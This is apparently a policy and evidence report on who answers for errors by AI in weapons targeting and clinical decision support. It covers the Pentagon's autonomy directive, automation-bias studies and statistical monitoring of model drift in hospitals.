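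Suppose a commander sends drones into a valley with 20 enemy tanks and orders them to attack whatever the model identifies as a tank. The model recognises 90% of tanks and mistakes 5% of tractors for tanks. If there are 10 tractors in the valley, the drones will attack 18 tanks on average and have about a 40% chance of also attacking at least one tractor. If the harvest has begun and there are 60 tractors, they will attack three tractors on average. The weapon is the same in both cases, and nobody approves the individual shots. The commander exercises judgement by finding out what is in the valley and deciding whether the expected losses are lawful and acceptable.

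That knowledge goes out of date, so the directive requires weapons to finish their attacks within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't do this must stop or get new instructions from the operator.

Just Security describes a case where such limits would be hard to apply. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, and who would answer for an unlawful attack if they did. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be 10 kilometres away after 20 minutes, so the search area would exceed 300 square kilometres. A commander who approved an attack on one visible group has made no judgement about everything else in an area that size. The order should say beforehand what the drones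 must do if the group breaks up. A commander who leaves this out is responsible for the omission. (Criminal guilt depends on stricter tests.)

The Pentagon has itself made the standard unclear. Directive 3000.09 defines weapons that attack without further human action and sets out how to approve them, but in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official says that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". The official also says that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. Software cannot bear responsibility, but the statement leaves out the people who labelled the images, tested the model and signed the approvals, some of whom knew more about the model's errors than any operator could.

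### Software that chooses targets for other weapons

These approvals cover the weapon, but a fatal error can begin in the target data. In the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled a military facility in reportedly outdated data, according to NOTUS. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the strike killed 175 people, most of them young girls. It cites the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who blames Palantir's targeting program, the Maven Smart System, and the officials behind it. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound but was separate from it by 2016, and nobody had updated the database.

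If Baker is right, even a perfect review of the missile would have made no difference. Someone needed to be responsible for the database, including checking the age of each entry before an officer relied on it.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should treat software as an autonomous weapon if it can select targets and direct attacks without an operator. This would close a gap, since one program may soon command thousands of drones. But it would not cover programs that only recommend targets and leave the decision to an officer, so a model such as Lavender, as +972 Magazine's sources described it, would still need no senior review. Congress or the Pentagon could cover such models by requiring a review of any software that recommends people or buildings for attack, whoever gives the final order.

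### The overdue directive and the Senate's proposals

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the updated directive by 3 September and a review of it every year. No new text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can apply. The defence committees may know more, because the secretary has to notify them of changes. Anyone signing an approval in the meantime should record which version they used.

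The update will also have to account for a new organisation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a single headquarters for its drone efforts, with some of the powers of a military service, to start operating by 1 October 2027. The 2023 directive makes the existing services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing weapons safely, testing them and requesting senior review. If the new command buys its own drones, it will need the same duties. Otherwise, a weapon could reach troops with no organisation clearly obliged to submit it for review.

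In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved provisions that would put much of the directive into law, as part of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes what they would require:

- designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force;
- supervision by operators, with means to intervene, end an attack or take manual control;
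- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target;
- a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- a ban on using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that the measure, part of which came from Senator Mark Kelly, would effectively override the president's order by keeping humans in lethal decisions. It would certainly stop the Pentagon from abolishing senior review just by issuing a new directive. But the committee also endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the military to make the most of them, and NOTUS notes that the bill does not specify what human judgement involves. An inspector would find it much harder to establish whether an operator understood enough to press a stop button than to check that the button exists.

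The record-keeping provision may be the most useful one for assigning responsibility. A weapon can store the image, the score, the threshold and the model version, even though nobody can put the full "logic" of a neural network into words. With these records, an investigator could tell whether a wrong attack came from a bad model, a low threshold or a reckless order.

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months. Horowitz, who had led the previous update, expected the military to insist on reliable weapons, but thought Congress should protect the human role in decisions to use force. Congress could address both points by specifying in law who must approve weapons and keep records, and leaving technical details to the directive.

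The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the bill to the full Senate. Kelly voted against it for other reasons, including its cost of $1.15 trillion. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include such safeguards. The provisions had not become law by early December. Negotiators often drop or rewrite a committee's proposals, so whether these duties bind anyone depends on the enacted text.

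### Britain and the United Nations

Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it directly. Military lawyers carry out the reviews. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires clearly established human responsibility for AI systems and a definition of how people will exercise control. The policy also rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one.

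The British rules differ more in how they assign the work. *JSP 936*, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers AI throughout defence, including software that is not part of a weapon, and requires major defence organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. An investigator looking into a targeting database would at least know which office to start with. But an officer who oversees all the AI in an organisation may know little about any particular weapon, whereas senior American officials review one weapon at a time.

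Countries have discussed common rules for lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. About 30 want a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. The US government does not, and argues that automated targeting can hit military targets more accurately and with less harm to civilians. That may be true of a well-tested weapon, but testers have to establish this performance for each weapon.

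On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks work by consensus, so either country can block a text. For now, the decision creates no new duty for commanders or weapons lawyers.

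### May a developer limit how armed forces use its model?

In early 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the general-purpose AI model Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against an American technology firm, and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

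The dispute concerned a model already in military use. NOTUS says Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer mention speculation that it played a part in the strike on the school.

Courts have ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon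 case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government argues that troops who depend on a model could die if its supplier withdrew it during an operation, and that elected officials and the officers under them answer for the use of force, while a company's managers do not. The June memorandum therefore orders agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which troops rely. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit the government's use of their products. The memorandum's wording is narrower, since it requires a repeated pattern of conduct, but one refusal in each of several negotiations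 might qualify.

One argument for limits is that the developer often knows best where its model fails. A company that hands over a model for any lawful use, knowing that it is unreliable for some of those uses, resembles the programmers in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example who left the use of their weapon to overconfident commanders. Requiring that a use be lawful also excludes little here, because American policy permits fully autonomous weapons once the right officials have approved them.

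These arguments are partly about different things. Whether a model is too unreliable to select targets is a factual question that independent testers could answer, but the objection to mass surveillance is moral and political, so no test could settle it. The government's worry about a sudden withdrawal applies mainly to a remote switch that lets the company enforce a limit during a battle, and less to a limit written into a contract.

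Medicine has a partial solution. A manufacturer states what its device is for, and under the EU's AI Act a hospital that changes a system's purpose can take on the developer's duties. A defence contract could likewise list the uses for which the developer has evidence and give the developer no means of disabling the model. To use the model for anything else, the armed forces would have to run their own tests and have a named official sign for the new use. A company that opposes autonomous weapons on principle would still have to decline the contract, and the Anthropic litigation may help settle how severely the government can penalise it for doing so.

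## What the clinician or operator can catch

Many rules rely on the person using a model to stop its mistakes. The EU's AI Act requires hospitals to appoint trained overseers, American law exempts some software from FDA review if a clinician can check its reasoning, and a Pentagon official places responsibility for the lawful use of weapons on the operator and the chain of command.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions a clinician or operator can hold. Someone *in the loop* approves each decision, someone *on the loop* watches and steps in when necessary, and someone *over the loop* sets the goals and reviews overall results. Only the first two are in a position to stop an individual error, and even they may be unable to. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility,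 but not the agency, to prevent harm".

### What a real check needs

Gaube and colleagues argue that overseers need enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. In practice, this means meeting five conditions, and an investigator can ask for evidence of each.

| Condition | How it can fail | Evidence that a deployer has met it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | An operator has two seconds for each target | Measured time per case at a normal workload |
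| Independent information | An officer sees only the score | Access to a source that the model did not use |
| Knowledge of the model's limits | A nurse does not know that the score misses many young patients | Training records and local error rates given to staff |
| Authority to refuse | A junior doctor needs permission to overrule the score | A written rule, and a log showing that staff use it |
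| No penalty for refusing | A manager ranks staff by how fast they clear alerts | Reviews that accept a reasonable refusal even when the model proved right |

A deployer can test the first condition by multiplying the expected number of alerts by the time each assessment takes. At the busiest Ohio department, Sepsis Watch would have produced 29 alerts a day, or 147 at a lower threshold. If an assessment takes ten minutes, 29 alerts take nearly five hours and 147 take more than 24 hours. A hospital that chose the lower threshold without adding staff would be responsible for the alerts that nobody properly checked.

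People can easily mistake a second look at the same data for independent information. For example, an officer who checked the Iranian girls' school against the outdated database would only have confirmed the error.

Formal authority may not be enough either. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a consultant surgeon worried that when AI gives a wrong answer confidently, "a junior doctor may not feel able to question it". The study interviewed only 22 people, so it cannot establish how often this happens. Doctors also have an incentive to follow a model, whatever the effect on the patient, if they face harsher criticism for wrongly overruling it than for wrongly following it.

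### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to act on a wrong output, or to do nothing because no alert appeared.

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

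| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how readers respond to supposed AI advice, not to a real product. The table also compares reading with right suggestions to reading with wrong ones, not to unaided reading. Part of each drop therefore comes from losing the help of a right suggestion, not from harm done by the wrong one.

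*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison, using commercial software. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with the software. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. Readers' median sensitivity for these cancers was 71% alone and 39% with the software. Eye tracking showed that they also fixated on these images slightly less often with the software.

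The software's false alarms did less damage. Among healthy women whom it wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared 21% when working alone and 39% with the software. Because everyone read alone first, both changes could simply mean that readers had become less willing to call women back in the second round.

In AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise manufacturers to set thresholds that avoid missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. They also advise against adding prompts, because prompts slow reading. Doing both will be hard, because a lower threshold produces more prompts.

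Experience gives some protection against software errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers called 63% of one set of brain scans normal when working alone, but only 23% when software marked false findings on them. Very experienced readers called 63% normal both times. Each group made only 30 such readings, and the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did make mistakes, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its senior staff are immune.

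### Explanations, and who reads first

A common remedy is to show people why the model gave its answer. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some descriptions included predictions from an ordinary model and others from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

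| What clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with 73.0% unaided |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations of the biased models pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians still did only slightly better with these explanations than without them, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

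In a newer experiment, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in 36.1% of cases, but in only 17.8% when a heat map showed where the software had found something, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. One likely reason is that radiologists can judge whether the highlighted patch is suspicious, which many hospital doctors cannot do reliably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to an AI output when it is harder to verify. If so, an explanation would help only people who have the skill and time to check it.

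Another remedy is to have the clinician decide before seeing the output. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane calls this the least demanding protection available, but it made little difference in the heat map experiment, which Pesapane also led. Radiologists who decided first and then saw a wrong recommendation abandoned a correct answer in 33.9% of cases, nearly as often as others followed wrong advice they saw from the start.

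The habit is still worth keeping because it records what the person thought. Pesapane also recommends writing one line about every disagreement with the model. After a year, a department would know where the model fails on its own patients and how often staff were right to overrule the model.

### A military identification task

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on a military task (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). (Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who presented the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.) They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to tell whether each aircraft was friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

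When the advice came from an AI, people who knew the least about AI changed their answer about 20% of the time. Those with a moderate background changed it 25% of the time, and those with the most background 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they counted every change, including changes from a wrong answer to a correct one, so these rates measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

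In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the first experiment. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the paper estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

This is encouraging, but it does not show that military training made the difference. The surveys took place three years apart, and the cadets were much better at the task. They got 77% correct during practice, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but other differences may remain. Also, no one's life depended on the answers in either survey.

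Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the aid had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. This distinction made little difference to the civilians. Trained operators may therefore make good use of honest test results, but an exaggerated claim about testing could mislead them more than it would mislead civilians.

### Ignoring good advice

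People also reject advice they should take, which researchers call *algorithm aversion* or automation neglect. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

They also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, but this figure is probably misleading because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in 44% of rounds, which comes to about 519 easier rounds with advice, and the researchers counted 516.

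Evidence from radiology is firmer. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The model ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its output did not improve their performance on average because they gave it too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposes letting the model read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians. This would prevent clinicians from underweighting the model's output in those cases, but they would not catch its mistakes there either, so somebody would have to recheck a sample.

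Warning staff to distrust a model may lead them to accept fewer wrong outputs but reject more correct ones. A hospital that reviews its overrides should count both kinds of error.

### When the two together do better

A person can improve on a model only by catching its errors. Suppose that screening software finds 85 of 100 cancers and a radiologist accepts all of those findings. If she also detects 71% of the remaining 15, as Taib's readers did when working alone, the two together find about 96. If she is reassured because the software flagged nothing and detects only 39%, they find about 91, so she adds about 6 cancers instead of 11.

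*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies in which AI generally helped clinicians, but the two together outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* gives a more optimistic view, citing growing evidence that the combination can do better than either alone.

In two studies of diagnosis from written cases, physicians using a language model did no better than the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) designed a workflow in which the software compared its own assessment with the physician's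 and pointed out disagreements. Their 70 physicians scored 82% to 85% with this help and 75% without it. The model alone scored about as well as the assisted physicians, or slightly better.

Everett's team used a version of GPT-4, and models have improved greatly since, so a physician today may have even less to add to a written case. But the people who write such cases have already chosen the relevant facts. On a ward, the clinician has to notice that the patient is confused or has stopped eating before any model can use that information.

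The evidence that clinicians and AI work well together is stronger in medical imaging. Pesapane describes a July 2026 study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists, which matters most to hospitals without a specialist. Hall (2025) reports a more modest benefit in a smaller study, where 12 radiologists had a 4% higher area under the curve with AI but no change in sensitivity or specificity.

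Good advice may also fail to produce a measurable benefit for patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics. ReachMD reports that treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI support and 2.0% of the others, although the support improved record-keeping and treatment plans. According to Epocrates, detecting a modest benefit would take more than 100,000 patients, so the trial does not rule one out.

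### Losing the skill to check

Someone who always works with a model may lose the ability to work without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a Polish study of colonoscopies, examinations in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards.

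If AI caused the whole drop, about 6 more patients in every 100 went home with an undetected growth. But the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to AI at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial, describes the evidence on loss of skill as scarce.

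A department can guard against loss of skill fairly easily by having staff do some examinations without AI and tracking the results. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that hospitals must commit to maintaining their pathologists' expertise, since meaningful oversight depends on it. The hospital has to do this because individual doctors seldom decide how often the software is on.

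### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, blaming the nearest human operator protects the system and the organisations behind it at that person's expense. The Patriot crews of 2003 could easily have ended up in this position if the inquiries had looked only at who fired.

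Suppose a drone operator approves or rejects 600 proposed targets in a five-hour shift, which leaves 30 seconds for each. The model is wrong about 1% of them, and exercises have shown that operators under these conditions catch half of its errors. The operator will then approve about three wrong targets per shift, or 30 in ten shifts. An inquiry into one of those attacks will find that the operator approved the target, but the officer who set the workload could have predicted roughly how many such attacks there would be.

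Operators may find it harder to catch a model's errors when the model is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen hundreds of correct outputs in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

To judge an operator fairly, an investigator could give the same case to other trained operators, mixed into a normal workload, with the same information and time. If most of them also miss the error, the fault lies mainly in how the work was arranged. If nearly all catch it, the operator has more to explain. A deployer should run the same test with known errors before telling a regulator or a commander that a human check makes the model safe.

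### Why the operator should still answer

Operators should still bear some responsibility, because they often have information that the model lacks. Krieger (2026), in *Clinical cognition in the age of cardiovascular AI*, gives the example of a patient whom a model rates as low risk but who has continuing chest pain, a changing ECG and low blood pressure. A competent doctor should overrule the score. Krieger also wants hospitals to specify in advance who must respond to an output and how to record disagreement.

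A doctor also owes the patient a duty that a software company's contract with the hospital cannot replace. Pesapane writes that a woman who asks whether a computer read her mammogram deserves more than "yes". Someone has to be able to tell her what the model found, whether the doctor agreed and why.

Dratsch told RSNA, the North American radiology society, that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help reduce automation bias. This is a good reason to hold people responsible for checks they can perform. Blaming them for errors they could not have caught would only encourage them to protect themselves, perhaps by refusing every doubtful output.

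In war, people also argue about who should decide to kill. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

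Ramos thinks AI that pointed out contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting it make the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers judge intent and context, while a model only compares patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where fewer things could cause errors.

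His own story counts against the claim that humans judge better, since a well-trained officer with several sources of information got it wrong. Testers could measure how often soldiers and models each misread such scenes, and the results may change as models improve. The story better supports having a commander who knows the decision is his and will account for it at once.

Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argues for human judgement on grounds other than accuracy, and would oppose autonomous weapons even if they followed the laws of war better than soldiers do. One possible reason for this view is that the law sets only a minimum, and a soldier may spare an enemy he could lawfully kill. But a civilian who would survive only because a machine made fewer mistakes has a strong reason to prefer the machine.

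The operator at the controls when an autonomous weapon fires can share responsibility for it with other people. A monograph from the US Army War College (2026) urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement for the entire engagement instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. An operator could then answer for ignoring a clear warning, and the commander for sending the weapon into a village and giving the operator too little time to look.

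## Checking performance after deployment

The person who answers an alert sees one case at a time. If a sepsis model starts to detect 70% of cases instead of 80%, a nurse is unlikely to notice, because she gets no alert for the cases it misses. Someone therefore has to track results across many patients, and that person or another must be able to act on them.

| Step | Who should own it | Usual failure |
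|---|---|---|
| Choose measures and limits | The clinician who owns the model, before it goes live | The hospital tracks only average accuracy, or only whether the software is running |
| Collect true outcomes | Quality staff | Staff review only patients who had alerts, so they never count the misses |
| Compare with a baseline | A named analyst | Nobody kept the results of local validation |
| Investigate | The analyst, with IT staff, clinicians and the developer | Each party checks its own part and stops there |
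| Retrain, restrict or switch off | The developer retrains; a named senior clinician restricts or switches off | Nobody on duty has the authority |

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that tools largely automate monitoring and warnings, while people still do much of the investigation and response. Only nine of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool had evaluated it in live use. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies and found that existing systems rarely connect such warnings to the people accountable for acting on them. If nobody is assigned to check for warnings, they can go unnoticed for weeks.

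### Measures, limits and true outcomes

For a sepsis alert, a hospital might track sensitivity, positive predictive value, the number of alerts per day and the share that staff respond to. It should break these down by ward and age group because an average can hide a decline in one group of patients, as Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*.

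The hospital can derive one limit from the ratio of harms it agreed on before validation. By the net benefit formula, alerts do more good than no alerts when TP > FP × t/(1 − t), which is the same as

TP/(TP + FP) > t.

The left-hand side is the positive predictive value. A hospital that considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm has a t of 10%, so it should act if fewer than one in ten alerts are correct. In the 2021 study of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan, 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, only two percentage points above that threshold.

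Outcomes are harder to get because, as Dolin and colleagues note, they are often delayed, costly or unavailable. To measure sensitivity, staff have to find the cases that the model missed, for example by reviewing every patient who received intravenous antibiotics and a random sample of the rest. A tumour that a cancer screening model misses may not be found until the next screening, years later.

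### Kinds of drift

Drift is a change in cases, equipment or practice that alters a model's performance after deployment. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change in the data.

| Kind | What changes | Example | How a hospital can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, but not the risk that goes with given inputs | The hospital opens a cancer ward | Compare recent inputs with those from validation |
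| Label shift | How common the outcome is | Influenza in winter | Track the number of confirmed cases |
| Concept drift | The risk that goes with given inputs | A new treatment makes a once-dangerous set of results less dangerous | Compare scores with true outcomes |

If sepsis becomes rarer but nothing else changes, a larger share of the hospital's alerts will be false. The hospital may then need a new threshold, but it has no reason to retrain the model.

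A hospital can check whether a model's inputs have changed without waiting for patient outcomes. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a simulation study using retinal photographs, found effective tools for detecting such changes but recommends testing them on shifts that a real product has already encountered. A change in inputs may be harmless, so it is only a reason to investigate.

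Drift can be slow. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than in the period it was trained on. The extra missed case lowers sensitivity by about 9 percentage points over nearly a decade.

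### When a successful alert looks false

An alert is supposed to change the patient's outcome, and this can distort measurements of the model's accuracy. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 80 of them and also raises 160 false alerts. Staff treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents some of the 80 from deteriorating. An analyst who counts only recorded deteriorations will classify the alerts for those patients as false.

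| Deteriorations that treatment prevents | Recorded sensitivity | Recorded positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 33% |
| 40 | 67% | 17% |
| 60 | 50% | 8% |

The model is equally good in all three rows, but it looks worse as the staff respond better. In the last row, a hospital with a 10% limit would switch off an alert that was preventing 60 emergencies. Retraining on these records would also make the model rate patients like those 60 as low risk.

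One remedy is to count the patients who were already seriously ill at the time of the alert, because later treatment does not change that. A clinician who doesn't know the score can judge this from the patient's record up to that time. The hospital can also repeat Stanford's comparison of patients just below the alert threshold with patients who just reached it, though Stanford's result was very uncertain. A third option is to withhold some alerts at random. This gives the strongest evidence, but it is hard to justify unless clinicians really doubt that the alert helps, so an ethics board should approve it first.

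### How long it takes to detect a decline

Suppose local validation found a sensitivity of 80%, and the hospital wants to know if it drops to 70%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false warning when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size. The number of confirmed cases it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% probability of a false warning, and the 0.842 from the 80% probability of detection. The square roots measure how much results vary by chance at each sensitivity. This gives (0.658 + 0.386)/0.1, or 10.44, and its square is about 109.

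An analyst can check a diagnostic model by counting how many of 109 confirmed cases it detected, and raise a warning if it detected 80 or fewer. A hospital with 20 confirmed cases a month needs nearly five and a half months to collect that many. If the model detects only 70% of cases instead of the expected 80%, it will miss about 33 patients in that time instead of 22, and there is still a one in five chance that the analyst raises no warning.

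The calculation treats the original 80% as exact. If that figure came from a sample no larger than the new one, the wait is longer, because the hospital needs about 231 cases from each period. Dolin and colleagues suggest that a hospital first decide how large a drop it can tolerate, then test whether the model has fallen further than that. This is sensible, since nobody should withdraw a model over half a percentage point, but it also lengthens the wait. With a tolerance of 5 points, showing that a model at 70% has exceeded the limit takes about 480 cases, or two years.

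Testing more often also raises the chance of a false warning. An analyst who runs a separate test at the 5% significance level every month has a 46% chance of at least one false warning in a year when nothing has changed. Some statistical methods account for repeated testing, and a hospital without a statistician should ask the developer to supply such a method.

### What a small hospital can do

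The 60-bed hospital in Kansas, which has 75 sepsis cases a year, would need about 17 months to collect 109 cases. It can still detect larger or different changes sooner.

| Change | Number needed | Time at the Kansas hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% | 109 cases | 17 months |
| Sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% | 29 cases | Under 5 months |
| Share of patients with an alert rises from 10% to 20% | 69 patients | 10 days |

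The check in the last row is much quicker because it uses data from every patient, not only those with sepsis. A small hospital should therefore watch the number of alerts and the share of missing laboratory results every week. A clinician should also read the record of every septic patient the model missed, which at 80% sensitivity means about 15 records a year. Three misses in a row from the same ward would not prove anything statistically, but they would be a good reason to check that ward's equipment. The hospital could also accept a 20% chance of a false warning, in which case it would need 53 cases instead of 109 and could collect them in eight and a half months.

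If ten hospitals of this size pooled their results, they would collect 109 cases in under two months and quickly detect a fault they share, such as a bad software update. Pooling would do little to reveal a fault at a single hospital. If sensitivity falls to 70% at one hospital and stays at 80% at the other nine, the pooled figure falls only to 79%, and detecting that drop takes about 10,000 cases, or 13 years. A pool should therefore also report each hospital's results separately. If performance declines at every hospital after an update, the developer has to explain it, and if it declines at only one, that hospital should look at its own data and practice.

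The developer is well placed to pool performance data from its customers because it knows which version each one uses. But it also benefits from good results, so an outside body should be able to see the data.

### From a warning to the off switch

An investigator should start with the data feed, since faults there are common and easy to repair. Suppose most of the extra misses come from one ward, where new monitors send breathing rates in a format that the model reads as blank. IT staff can fix this in a day. If a developer retrained the model without checking the feed, the retraining would make it ignore breathing rates.

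If the data feed is sound, the next step is to check for changes in the patients, clinical practice, the model version and how staff respond. Retraining suits a lasting change in patients or practice, but it is slow, and the new version needs validating. Restricting the model to certain wards or raising its threshold takes minutes. Switching it off is right when its alerts do more harm than good or when nobody yet knows what is wrong.

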